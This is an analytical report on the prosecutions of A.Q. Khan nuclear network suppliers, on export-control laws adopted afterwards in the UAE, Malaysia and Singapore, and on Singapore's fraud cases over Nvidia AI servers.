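| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Aiding the manufacture of nuclear weapons | 24 months, suspended, 2012 | About 5 months, before trial | Destroyed evidence; plea deal |
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | Same | 50 months, 2012 | About 50 months, before trial | Same |
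| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | Same | 41 months, 2012 | About 41 months, before trial | Same |
| Henk Slebos | Netherlands | Unlicensed exports to Pakistan | 18 months, 6 of them suspended | Served his term in 2011 | Proof of specific unlicensed shipments |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | Export-control offences | 18 years on paper | Mostly house arrest | Plea deal |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Part in the smuggling ring | 13 years, suspended, 2008 | Mostly house arrest | Plea deal; serious illness |
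| Johan Meyer | South Africa | No conviction reported | State's witness | None reported | Cooperation with prosecutors |
| Peter Griffin | Britain | None | No prosecution | None | British customs had approved his exports |
| Güneş Cire and other Turkish suppliers | Turkey | Criminal case opened in 2004 | Still pending in 2012 | Cire died in custody, 2004 | No testimony from abroad |

### No offence to charge

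Malaysia held Tahir, who coordinated Libya's order, for four years under an internal security law that required no charge, and never charged him. He spent about as long in custody as anyone convicted in Europe. Time (2011) reported that Malaysia's controls on nuclear technology were so weak that much of what he had done was legal. Nobody prosecuted the directors and employees of SCOPE or the former head of Bikar Metal Asia, SCOPE's metal supplier.

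In April 2004 the governor of the UAE's central bank said the government had shut down the company SMB, frozen all its accounts and formed a committee to investigate it, Dawn reported. He announced no charges, and Albright and Rietz mention no UAE case in their survey of the prosecutions.

According to Time, Britain could not prosecute Peter Griffin, the British supplier, because he had sold material and equipment with the approval of British customs. Time also reports that he denies knowing he was working on enrichment technology. The explanation for not prosecuting him is incomplete, because customs approval would cover goods leaving Britain, while the Malaysian allegations, which Griffin and his son also deny, concerned parts that never went to Britain.

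European law had similar gaps when Khan was buying for Pakistan. In the late 1970s Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who had studied with Khan in Delft, arranged for a Dutch company to export more than 6,000 rotor tubes. The company escaped punishment in 1984 because prosecutors could not prove that the tubes had been developed specifically for centrifuges, according to *Key Khan network middleman convicted* (Slijper 2005). In Germany, licensing covered only goods on one part of the control list until the early 1990s. PRIF, a German peace research institute, found that some acts of proliferation therefore could not be prosecuted, and that key officials showed little interest in tips from foreign intelligence agencies.

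### Conduct abroad

The Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers, did much of their work for Khan outside Switzerland. Prosecutors charged Friedrich and his sons Urs and Marco with aiding the manufacture of nuclear weapons. *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (Bundesstrafgericht, 2012), the judgment of Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court, lists 13 counts, which include equipping SCOPE's factory, making centrifuge parts there and shipping them to Dubai. The counts also cover the training of technicians in Dubai and Turkey.

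Swiss law punishes such conduct abroad only if the offender is Swiss or lives in Switzerland and the conduct violates an international agreement that binds the country. The judges had trouble with the second condition because the Non-Proliferation Treaty addresses governments, not individuals, but they still convicted Urs Tinner for his work at the Malaysian factory. According to the Malaysian police, the factory had broken no law.

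The prosecutors also had to show that the work was for weapons, because a centrifuge plant can enrich uranium for reactors as well as bombs. During the investigation, neither Friedrich nor Marco clearly admitted knowing that they were helping a weapons programme. An expert from Urenco, the European enrichment company whose designs Khan had copied, examined the equipment and plans and ruled out any purpose except enriching uranium for weapons. The court inferred intent from all the circumstances, especially the Tinners' knowledge of Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests.

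### Evidence in other countries

Germany had a suitable law and a suspect in custody, but much of its evidence was in other countries. Gotthard Lerch had helped design and make the piping, built by his associates in South Africa, for Libya's enrichment plant. DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia* reports that he had been under suspicion over missing centrifuge blueprints since the 1980s but had never been convicted. Swiss authorities arrested him in 2004 and sent him to Germany the next year, on condition that Germany drop a treason charge.

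At his first trial, in Mannheim in 2006, the defence questioned the legal grounds for the extradition, and the prosecutor conceded that the court might not be competent to try the case, as Dawn's *Briton accused of helping Libya build N-bomb* reported. The court then stopped the trial because the judges doubted that it could be fair. Prosecutors and investigators had documents "about which the court knew nothing", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *German guilty of aiding Libya with nukes*.

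A second trial, in Stuttgart, ended in a plea deal in October 2008. Sigrid Hegmann, one of the prosecutors, attributed the deal to a lack of foreign legal assistance, according to a cable from the US consulate in Frankfurt published in Scoop's *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008). Germany had sent 15 requests for assistance, but only Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia had responded fully. Other governments, including the United States and Britain, had replied in part or not at all. South Africa's refusal hurt the case most, because prosecutors thought much of the evidence was there.

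Some of the evidence that other countries provided could not be used in court. Malaysia would not let Tahir travel to Germany and sent a written statement instead. German law entitles a defendant to cross-examine his accusers, so the statement was inadmissible, according to Time, though the presiding judge praised Malaysia's cooperation. Swiss prosecutors later questioned Tahir by telephone, but the Swiss Federal Criminal Court found no record that he had been given the formal instructions a witness must receive, so his account could not count as testimony. The Urenco expert's findings had the same defect.

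South Africa seemed to have the strongest case. In September 2004 its authorities seized 11 containers of equipment, already packed for shipping, along with extensive documentation. Johan Meyer, who had been involved in the work, agreed to testify against Gerhard Wisser, a German resident in South Africa, and Wisser's Swiss colleague Daniel Geiges. But when prosecutors asked for American experts, the US government insisted on a closed trial, which South African law did not permit. Time reports that the prosecutors then made plea deals because they feared their case was too weak. This is surprising given what had been seized, but they may have needed the experts to explain to a court what the equipment was for.

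Wisser pleaded guilty and received an 18-year sentence, according to Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*. Geiges, who was seriously ill with cancer, received a suspended 13-year sentence in February 2008. According to Albright and Rietz, the two men's real punishment was five years of conditional imprisonment, mostly under house arrest.

The Turkish case began in 2004 against two companies and their owners, whose workshops had assembled centrifuge motors. It also named Slebos and Urs Tinner. According to US cables described in Stop Wapenhandel's *Turkish authorities cannot find Dutch nuclear proliferator*, Switzerland and the Netherlands had still not answered Turkey's request for written testimony from the two men by January 2009. The Dutch justice ministry later said it could find no such request. In 2012 the Istanbul court was asking Interpol to help find Slebos's address,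 although his business was listed in the online yellow pages.

### The CIA and the Tinner files

On 18 June 2003 the Tinners signed a contract with a CIA front company that involved a payment of one million dollars. When Swiss authorities began to investigate the family, senior US officials pressed them to treat it leniently. The officials also wanted Switzerland not to prosecute the CIA officers who had operated there. In August 2007 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, refused to authorise charges of spying or unlawful acts for a foreign state.

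That November the council secretly ordered the police to destroy the material they had seized from the family. The justice ministry had argued that the files were dangerous and that the United States wanted them handed over or destroyed. It also told the council that the investigation would probably have to end for lack of evidence. Albright and Rietz count about 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives.

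The security argument for destroying the files had some merit, because they included detailed designs for nuclear warheads. But the designs had long been in digital form, and an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2011) noted that copies had turned up in Thailand, Malaysia and South Africa. A parliamentary oversight body judged the destruction disproportionate.

The case continued despite the council's order to destroy evidence. In December 2008 the prosecutor found a copy of the federal police's final report, with 39 folders of attachments, in an archive. Investigators had also sent 22 requests for assistance to 17 countries. These requests produced documents and witness interviews, and the council could not destroy what other governments held. The prosecutors rebuilt enough of the case to obtain guilty pleas.

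The judges accepted the deal reluctantly. The presiding judge, Walter Wüthrich, said an ordinary trial might collapse without a conviction. He criticised the destruction of the files and the lack of legal assistance from the United States. The court had traced 25.6 million Swiss francs in payments to the family, most of it from Tahir, but could not establish their actual earnings because the accounts were gone. It gave them little credit for helping the CIA, since they refused to describe what they had done and seemed to have acted mainly out of fear and for money.

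The CIA contract also affected the later case of a subcontractor who had designed an electronic control system for 64 centrifuges on Marco Tinner's orders. Prosecutors charged him only for work after 18 June 2003, apparently because they believed he had not known the system's purpose until Marco told him that day about working with the Americans. The Bundesstrafgericht acquitted him in its *Urteil vom 12. November 2014* (2014). It held that the Tinners had stopped aiding the weapons programme when they began working with the Americans, which left no crime for the subcontractor to assist.

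### Maximum sentences and plea deals

The most serious offences carried maximum terms of 15 years in Germany and 10 in Switzerland, but they were difficult to prove. The Swiss maximum applies to an exporter who knowingly helps to make nuclear weapons. One who does so through conscious negligence faces at most 12 months, and deliberately failing to report a suspicious export is only a minor offence. The same shipment could therefore bring anything from a fine to 10 years in prison, depending on what a court could establish about the exporter's knowledge.

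Plea deals lowered the sentences further. The Swiss shortened procedure allowed no more than five years. Friedrich Tinner received 24 months, a fifth of the statutory maximum, and the judges, who saw him as the ringleader, could not understand why the deal did not give him a longer sentence. Both his sons were sentenced to the time they had already spent in detention, as The Express Tribune's *Switzerland sentences three AQ Khan network affiliates* (2012) and the court's dates confirm.

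In Germany, the prosecution and defence agreed that Lerch's sentence would not exceed six years. According to the consulate's cable, he admitted to being a long-time associate of Khan, but DW's *Nuclear Advice* (2008) reported that a prosecutor told the court he had not been a member of Khan's network. The prosecutor's statement may have mattered, since belonging to a group committed to building nuclear weapons was one of the grounds on which an exporter could face the 15-year maximum. The judge credited Lerch with 22 months of detention and took off another year because the proceedings had lasted almost four years. Lerch also had to pay €3.5 million, roughly what he was thought to have earned from the network. This was probably the heavier penalty, since he was 65 and going home.

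### Political protection

Khan confessed in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him on condition that he help investigators uncover the network. Khan remained under house arrest, but by 2009 he was free to move around Pakistan. According to Time, his standing as a national hero made harsher treatment politically impossible.

Pakistan passed a new export law in September 2004 with prison terms of up to 14 years. Its foreign minister said the law would not apply retroactively. But older rules had already required a certificate for exports of nuclear equipment, and Lin found no sign that Khan had relied on loopholes in those rules. He worked with little or no oversight and was pardoned before any court could decide which rules he had broken.

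Khan later withdrew the confession and said that Musharraf had made him a scapegoat for dealings the government knew about. Albright and Rietz give this claim little credence. Pakistan has refused to let foreign investigators question Khan, who knew the most about the network, so prosecutors in other countries never had his testimony.

### Were the acts legal where they took place?

The Carnegie Endowment's *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (2006) said that the network's members "exploited voids in national and international export control laws". The evidence supports this claim for Malaysia and the UAE. The claim also fits the early Dutch and German cases, and perhaps Griffin's.

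Prosecutors in Germany, Switzerland and South Africa obtained guilty pleas but very little prison time. They had laws to use but lacked witnesses and documents, often because a friendly government was withholding them. Weak laws therefore do not explain these results, and working in a country with weak laws did not always protect a supplier, as Urs Tinner's conviction showed.

Prosecutors needed to prove much less in Slebos's case. In 1985 a court sentenced him to a year in prison for the 1983 oscilloscope shipment to the UAE, which he made after the Dutch authorities had warned him that it needed a licence. In 1986 an appeals court reduced this to a six-month suspended sentence and a fine, partly because prosecutors had not proved that he intended the shipment for nuclear use.

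In December 2005, on narrower charges than two decades earlier, a court in Alkmaar convicted Slebos of five unlicensed exports to a Pakistani institute widely thought to buy for Khan's laboratory. The goods were graphite, bearings, pressure gauges, O-rings and triethanolamine, a chemical. The offence was shipping them without a licence, and the evidence did not depend on Tahir, the CIA or a factory in South Africa. After further proceedings, his sentence was 18 months, six of them suspended, and €135,000 in fines.

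Even this case began only after Germany and the United States asked the Dutch to act in 2001. Dutch intelligence had been watching Slebos since the late 1970s, and Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch anti-arms-trade group, argues that the services preferred to keep watching him. He served his prison term in 2011, more than 30 years after he began supplying Khan.

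## New export laws in the hubs after 2004

No court in Malaysia or the UAE convicted members of Khan's network, and the law in both countries barely covered what the network had shipped. The UAE passed an export control law in 2007 and Malaysia passed one in 2010. Singapore's had been in force since January 2003. None of the three belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the outside pressure came from a new United Nations obligation and a US threat to slow the hubs' trade in American goods.

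### Security Council Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* on 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession. It bars every UN member from supporting non-state actors who try to acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires members to adopt and enforce laws against such attempts. They must also control weapons-related materials at home, including by guarding them, policing borders and regulating exports.

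The export duty matters most for a hub. The Security Council specifically included transit, trans-shipment and re-export, along with brokering and the financing and transport of shipments. States must also have end-user controls and criminal or civil penalties. Chatham House, a London research institute, points out that the duty to maintain domestic controls is not limited to private recipients. A hub must therefore also control shipments to foreign governments, such as those that bought from Khan.

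However, the resolution requires only "appropriate effective" controls. Each state chooses its own licensing office and penalties, and the six-month deadline applied to a first report, not to a working system. A Security Council committee examines the reports and tells the Council how implementation is going, but it cannot inspect ports, seize cargo or fine governments. To punish a state that ignored the resolution, the Council would need a new decision, which any permanent member could veto.

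*UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, notes that the resolution "was not easily adopted". The Security Council's fifteen members were telling all other governments what laws to pass, and a proposal to add an inspectorate would probably have met more resistance.

Most governments have met the duty to report. By March 2026, 185 states had filed a first report and 157 had named a contact point (Security Council Report, 2026). According to a United Nations account of a 2025 briefing, eight states had never reported, and 24 states had made 33 requests for help. These figures measure paperwork, and a state can file a report before issuing any licences. The committee's experts can offer advice, but the UK Government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* says "unwarranted objections" have kept them away from outreach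 events.

### The threat of Country Group C

The United States could threaten something more immediate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Country Group C* (2007), a notice published on 26 February, proposed a list of "destinations of diversion concern". BIS offered five criteria and said it might add others:

- the volume of transit and transshipment;
- inadequate controls on exports and re-exports;
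- a demonstrated inability to control diversion;
- a government not directly involved in the diversion;
- a government unwilling or unable to help the United States intercept goods.

The group was thus meant for governments that let smuggling happen but did not organise it. Listing would have brought no fine, but exporters might have needed licences for more goods, and BIS might have reviewed applications more strictly, attached more conditions and delayed approvals while officials checked end users. The immediate burden would have fallen on US exporters and on lawful importers in the hub, who would have had a reason to press their government for better controls.

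The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed two weeks for comments and published the nine it received in its *Record of Comments* (2007). Two electronics companies, Hittite Microwave and Extreme Networks, objected that they could not judge the effect of a list with no countries on it. The Wisconsin Project supported the plan and wanted the UAE among the first countries listed. It also asked BIS to consider how much a hub traded with countries such as Iran. The export manager of Pacific Sky Supply, a US company, proposed listing Malaysia for its "unwillingness to cooperate" with US interdiction. She called Singapore "questionable" but said she did not know whether it cooperated.

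The Telecommunications Industry Association, with 600 member companies, strongly opposed the plan. It said export-control classifications covered about 80 percent of the telecommunications business and that, by some estimates, large firms already spent more than $637,000 a year on compliance. Some members ran their own distribution hubs in countries BIS might list. The association also predicted that delays would push buyers towards foreign products that might be less secure. This objection was serious for any product that foreign companies also made, because a smuggler could buy the substitute and ship it by the same route.

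On 12 March, the day comments closed, the UAE's economy minister, Sheikha Lubna al-Qassimi, said she was "very confident" that her country would stay off the list. She cited a new export control law, then awaiting approval, which the UAE had written with the US Commerce Department, according to Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S.* (2007). *UAE Moved From Naughty to Nice List* (Burns, 2007) quotes a Financial Times report that Christopher Padilla, the assistant secretary who had signed the notice, told US officials the UAE would not be on the list. Padilla made this decision after talks with the minister and after the UAE cabinet approved a draft law.

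BIS excused the UAE, the most obvious candidate for Country Group C, within three weeks of publishing the notice. Burns wondered whether Halliburton's plan to move its offices to Dubai had played a part, but offered no evidence. BIS never put any country in the group, which remained in its regulations as a reserved heading. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that in July 2026 BIS instead moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members get more favourable treatment.

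### The UAE's law of 2007

The UAE's president issued Federal Law No. 13 on 31 August 2007. The state news agency, WAM, summarised it in *UAE President issues law on commodities subject to import and export control* (2007). The law required traders to get prior consent to export or re-export strategic goods, and it regulated transshipment through UAE ports. Its brokering rules extended to deals that moved goods between two other countries. A catch-all provision covered unlisted goods when the people involved knew the goods might be used in conventional arms or weapons of mass destruction. The law did not control imports of strategic goods, on the grounds that the exporting country would already do so.

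The UAE's drafters took the strategic goods rules from Singapore, which they saw as a similar trading hub. One of them explained this to US officials at a workshop in September 2007, according to US Embassy Abu Dhabi's *Successful US-UAE Legal/Regulatory Workshop* (2007). He said the law covered the free zones as well because most re-exports went through them. The UAE had also copied Singapore's control list, which Singapore was preparing to replace. The new list, due in January 2008, would add more than 1,000 items, many of them from the international regimes for missile technology and for conventional arms and related dual-use goods.

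Accounts of the penalties differ. WAM reported a maximum of one year in prison and a fine of AED 1 million (about $270,000). Morgan Lewis' *Overview of the UAE's Export Control Regime* (2020) gives a minimum of one year in prison, a fine of up to AED 500,000, or both. Elsewhere it gives a fine of only AED 50,000 for trading without a licence. A 2008 amendment may explain some of the difference. Even the largest of these fines is less than a tenth of the value of SCOPE's single order for Libya.

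At the workshop, UAE officials asked how to set up a licensing system and, according to the embassy, "appeared shocked" by the number of licences the United States issued. They doubted they had the technical experts to review applications. They also asked Washington for advance notice of US-licensed goods travelling to or through the UAE. The request was sensible, because officials in a trading country see sealed containers of goods made elsewhere, while the licensing government knows what the goods are and who is supposed to receive them. The US delegation promised to take the idea back to Washington. Nearly two years later, a Dubai police representative was still saying such notice would be helpful.

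By then the law was in force, but the UAE did not yet have a system to administer it. A second cable, from the US Embassy Abu Dhabi (2009), describes a June 2009 meeting. The cabinet-level committee responsible for the law had first met only that May. Officials had not yet drafted the implementing regulations or set up a licensing authority, so traders had no regular way to obtain the permits the law required. The control list was still the one from 2007. The law also did not cover goods that stayed on board a ship during a UAE port call, unless officials already had grounds for suspicion.

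The UAE delegation said officials at one port screened about 1,000 items of cargo a day and picked out five to ten, or at most 1 percent, for closer inspection. It also said the UAE had stopped shipments from China, and that Chinese intelligence had agreed to take some of them back. The Americans worried that the sellers would send the goods again. The UAE said it had told the United States what it was stopping, but US diplomats had no record of this.

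The cable describes one prosecution, over a shipment of zirconium, a metal with nuclear uses. The court dismissed the case, and prosecutors were appealing. The judge noted that the control list covered zirconium rods, but the item was a pipe. Expert witnesses apparently stressed the metal's harmless uses, as Malaysian experts had with SCOPE's parts. A catch-all provision can overcome this problem, but only if prosecutors can prove what the trader knew.

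The two cables and Morgan Lewis' 2020 overview give no totals for licences, seizures or convictions. The lack of figures may be partly deliberate. When the US delegation recommended publicising prosecutions to deter others, the UAE side replied that publicity could harm its relations with other countries.

### Singapore's and Malaysia's laws

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires permits for exports, transshipment and transit of strategic goods. It also regulates brokering and has a catch-all for unlisted goods that a trader knows or suspects are meant for weapons of mass destruction. A first offender faces up to two years in prison and a fine of S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater. Because the fine can rise with the value of the goods, it is harder for a smuggler to treat as a business expense than the UAE's fixed fines.

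Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 covers the same kinds of movement, as well as brokering, and carries much heavier penalties than the other two laws. Its catch-all provision applies to unlisted items that may contribute to a weapons programme, and Malaysia based its 2025 permit requirement for US AI chips on this provision. SCOPE would have needed a permit under the Act if its parts were on the list.

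### How far US pressure explains the timing

Singapore's Act was already four years old when BIS proposed Country Group C, so US pressure cannot have worked through that proposal there. The proposal clearly mattered in the UAE, although it did not start the process. The drafter at the 2007 workshop said work on the law had begun about three years earlier, when the government consulted some 20 public and private institutions. He mentioned both Resolution 1540 and US-sponsored workshops as influences. The Khan revelations had also embarrassed Dubai by then.

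The events of March 2007 are hard to explain without the threat. That month the UAE cabinet approved the draft law, and the economy minister publicly linked it to her country's exclusion from Country Group C. The government also shut down Mayrow General Trading, a Dubai company. The UAE had resisted US complaints about the company since 2005, according to Albright, Brannan and Scheel (2009), in *Iranian Entities' Illicit Military Procurement Networks*.

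BIS dropped its threat in exchange for a draft export law. The president issued the law five months later, but almost two years after that, the UAE still had no licensing authority. A deadline tied to the first licences, or to an updated control list, might have produced a working system sooner. Resolution 1540 could not provide such a deadline, because the UAE could report a new law to the committee whether or not anyone was applying it.

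The evidence for Malaysia is weaker. Its parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, days before the prime minister attended a nuclear security summit in Washington. The timing suggests that the government wanted a new law to present at the summit, but by then BIS had stopped pursuing a list that might have included Malaysia.

### Iranian orders through Dubai and Malaysia

Mayrow's closure showed what could happen when one hub acted and another did not. Albright and colleagues summarise a US indictment, unsealed in September 2008, that accused 16 foreign people and companies of buying American electronics for Iran, including microcontrollers and satellite positioning units. No court had tried the case when they wrote. The US government said some of the components could be used in roadside bombs like those found in Iraq and Afghanistan. The case did not involve nuclear goods,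 but Albright and colleagues argue that Iran's nuclear buyers used similar methods.

The indictment lists 18 completed or attempted purchases through Dubai between January 2004 and late 2006. Four companies with the same address and the same two managers placed most of the orders, so no single company appeared to be buying much. They allegedly lied about the end user. For example, the paperwork for 120 programmable chips from California named a destination in Egypt, but the chips went to Iran through Dubai.

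Another 13 alleged purchases involved a group of companies centred on Vast Solution, in Malaysia. The first dates from November 2006. Mayrow took part in several of the early purchases but does not appear on the list after February 2007, while Vast Solution's role grows. Albright and colleagues conclude that the Malaysian network gradually replaced the one in Dubai. However, the buyers had begun using Malaysia before the closure, so the UAE's action probably sped up a move already under way. The record is incomplete because it contains only purchases that US investigators found.

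The Malaysian orders used equally simple deceptions. In early 2007 an executive of an Iranian company allegedly told Vast Solution to name a Malaysian university as the end user of some inclinometers, instruments that measure tilt, adding that it could use "any other company as end-user that you think is better". Later that year the same Iranian company allegedly obtained more inclinometers through a firm in Britain, which named the University of Manchester as the end user. Strict national controls did not prevent this, because the American seller could not easily tell that the statement was false.

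The indictment also alleges that a company in Singapore received 211 radio control devices and accessories from Chicago and sent them to Iran by air on Vast Solution's instructions. Singapore's Act was in force, but it would have applied only if the devices were on its control list or the company had reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction, and a part for a roadside bomb could meet neither condition.

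These purchases are a poor test of the new laws because Malaysia had not yet passed its Act and the UAE closed Mayrow five months before its own law appeared. They show that a government could stop a trading company without a strategic trade law if it wanted to, and that the buyers could continue buying from another country. In September 2008 BIS put 108 parties linked to the networks on the Entity List.

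### The UAE's second law and the Pakistani network

The UAE gradually fixed the defects of its first system. In July 2020 it expanded its control list, which by then matched the lists of the main supplier groups, though the UAE belonged to none of them. It then passed a new law, the UAE Government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (43) of 2021 on the Goods Subject to Non-Proliferation* (2021). Listed goods now need a permit even if they pass through a port without leaving the ship. A UAE Cabinet regulation makes the Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation responsible for issuing permits.

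Officials may also seize unlisted goods when they have enough evidence to suspect a weapons use, or when the end user is on a national or international sanctions list. Brokers may not arrange a deal if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the goods will contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Violators face at least a year in prison, a fine of AED 100,000 to 1 million, or both. A company can be fined up to AED 2 million, and a court can close it. The law added administrative fines, which US officials had recommended in 2009.

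One article addresses the problem that had weakened the Khan prosecutions by letting the UAE give information to a foreign government that is investigating a foreign person for a related crime on that government's territory. The UAE must approve each request and can attach conditions, so foreign prosecutors still depend on its willingness to help.

A Pakistani procurement network offers a better test of the UAE's controls because it operated under both laws. The Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* traces it through trade data, company registers and website records up to June 2023. A UAE company, Pegasus General Trading, had been sending large amounts of dual-use goods to a firm in Islamabad since at least 2014. Customers of the two companies included Khan Research Laboratories, the centre that A.Q. Khan once headed. The United States put Pegasus on the Entity List for trying to obtain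 American goods for Pakistan's nuclear programme and for giving false information during an end-use check. Other companies then took over the trade:

| UAE company | Start | US listing | Trade after the previous company's listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | Trading by 2014 | March 2020 | – |
| Odyssey | Business licence in May 2020 | February 2022 | More than 80 shipments to its main Pakistani customer from April 2021 |
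| Taantu | Incorporated in March 2022 | None by June 2023 | More than 40 shipments to the same customer from July to December 2022 |

The Wisconsin Project infers from shared personnel, addresses and internet servers that the companies belonged to one network. The evidence is strong for Odyssey, because one of its shareholders was the registered manager of Pegasus. It is weaker for Taantu, which the Project links to the network mainly by its timing, its only known customer and a server in Pakistan. The shipping data also cannot show that each item needed a UAE permit, since many dual-use goods fall below the control thresholds.

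The Project describes only US action against the network and mentions no seizure or prosecution in the UAE. The 2021 law would have allowed officials to seize even unlisted goods that they suspected were for a nuclear weapons programme. A US listing alone may not have been enough to justify a seizure, because the Entity List is neither a UAE list nor an international one. But the UAE's own company records showed the connection between Pegasus and Odyssey, and Odyssey received its business licence two months after Washington publicly named Pegasus.

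## Singapore: the server fraud cases and the Megaspeed investigation

Nvidia, the US company that designs most of the chips in these cases, billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Two years earlier the figure was $2.3 billion, according to Shilov (2025), in *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*. By billing, Singapore had become Nvidia's second-largest market, with 18 percent of its revenue, but very few of the goods went there. Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*. Nvidia put the share at less than 2 percent.

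The gap looked suspicious because the US government was investigating whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had bought restricted chips through third parties in Singapore and elsewhere. Nvidia replied that its filings listed billing addresses, not delivery addresses. AsiaOne's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs and Singapore laws* quotes a company statement that many customers used their Singapore entities to buy products bound for the United States and the West. CNA's *DeepSeek-Nvidia chips* reports that Singapore's trade ministry repeated Nvidia's account on 1 February 2025.

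This explanation is plausible, so the billing figure alone is not evidence of smuggling. A US company that pays through its Singapore office for chips going to Texas adds to Singapore's total. But so does a trader billed in Singapore who has chips delivered to Malaysia and then sends them to China, and Singapore's customs officers would see neither shipment. The share that did arrive in Singapore could also be worth a lot, since one percent of Nvidia's revenue that year was about $1.3 billion, more than three times the value of the servers in Singapore's first fraud charges.

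Those servers may not be included in Nvidia's Singapore total. When a company such as Dell buys chips, builds them into servers and sells the servers to a Singapore firm, Nvidia's customer is Dell. Nvidia has since begun reporting revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters. On that basis, the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for 98 percent of sales in the 2026 fiscal year, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. The new method removed the large Singapore figure from the accounts, regardless of any change in the trade itself.

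### The fraud charges

On 26 February 2025, Singapore police and customs officers raided 22 locations. They arrested nine people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*, and prosecutors charged three men the next day. K Shanmugam, the law and home affairs minister, said an anonymous tip-off had started the investigation and no foreign government had asked for it. The Straits Times says the case came to light after the US inquiry into DeepSeek. Both accounts could be right, since the tipster may have read about that inquiry.

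Shanmugam said on 3 March that two US server makers, Dell and Super Micro, had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia (CNA, *Probe on Nvidia exports*). The authorities initially assessed that the servers contained Nvidia chips under US export control. Shanmugam did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia. Those in the three men's cases were worth roughly US$390 million.

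Prosecutors have since charged two more people and six companies:

| Date | Defendants | Main charge | Alleged conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, chief executive and head of sales of the Aperia Group | Conspiracy to commit fraud | Falsely assuring a supplier in 2024 that the servers would go only to the authorised end user |
| February 2025 | Li Ming, controller of Luxuriate Your Life | Fraud by false representation | Falsely naming that company as the end user in 2023 |
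| April 2026 | Jenny Lim, chief financial officer of the Aperia Group | Conspiracy to commit fraud | Misleading Dell in 2024 that Aperia International would be the end user |
| July 2026 | Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech, Aperia Cloud Services (II) and Luxuriate Your Life | False representation | False statements to server suppliers |
| November 2026 | Shi Bingzhe, Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Acquiring the benefits of criminal conduct | Buying 917 servers from Aperia International |

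Wei, Woon and Lim also face money-laundering charges, and Li faces a fraudulent trading charge. According to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026), prosecutors allege that the Aperia executives made false assurances to Dell, Super Micro and the Taiwanese company Asus from November 2023 until February 2025. Wei allegedly used more than S$38 million of the proceeds to buy a house. Police have prohibited its sale and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Wei's lawyer says the charges are mistaken.

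Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. Press reports up to the beginning of December 2026 mention no trial or plea by any of the defendants.

### Why the alleged crime is lying to the supplier

Singapore does not treat a shipment to Malaysia as a crime merely because the United States would require a licence to send the goods on from there. None of the reported charges is under Singapore's export law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act.

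In February 2025, Singapore's trade ministry said it expected US companies to comply with both US export controls and local laws. On 12 November 2026, the home affairs ministry said Singapore did not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries, but would not condone companies that used fraud to get around them, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). The word "unilateral" matters because Singapore's own control list draws on lists that international supplier groups have agreed.

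Fraud law gave prosecutors a way to act within this policy. US rules give Dell and Super Micro strong reasons to ask buyers who will use their servers. A buyer in Singapore who lies to obtain the servers can face a charge of defrauding the supplier. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the servers reached China, and they brought the first charges while the government was still asking where the servers had gone. The same approach would have been of little use against SCOPE, the Khan network's Malaysian factory, because the police account of that case mentions no end-user statement.

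The first three defendants face up to 20 years in prison, compared with two years for a first offence under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act.

However, a buyer who did not lie would not have committed fraud, even if he then sent the servers to China. Prosecutors also need the supplier's records and staff to prove what the buyer said, and Singapore's police say they got only "limited cooperation" from Super Micro. Presenting Super Micro as a victim is also difficult because US prosecutors charged its co-founder and two others in March 2026 with helping to smuggle AI servers to China. The company is not a defendant in that separate case, but a defence lawyer in Singapore could use it to argue that the supplier knew more than it admitted.

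### The 917 servers

The charges of 13 November 2026 extended the case to Shi, a buyer who had not dealt with Dell or Super Micro himself. Shi sat on Superphi's board and was also NJ Global Financial's chief operating officer. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the two firms allegedly acquired the 917 servers from Aperia International through 41 separate transactions. Shi faces one count for each transaction, NJ Global Financial faces 35 counts and Superphi six.

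Singapore's charges rest on the claim that Aperia obtained the servers by deceiving its suppliers. They do not allege smuggling, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* refers to "smuggled servers". If the claim is true, the servers are the proceeds of crime, and anyone who bought them with reasonable grounds to know this also committed an offence. Prosecutors could therefore pursue later buyers as well as the person who made the false statement, but they will probably have to prove the original fraud first.

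The 917 servers were worth just over US$100 million, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. That is about $109,000 each, less than half of what Megaspeed, another company under investigation, recorded for servers with Nvidia's H100 chips. Some of the 917 may therefore have been less powerful. The authorities have said only that the equipment may have contained Nvidia chips.

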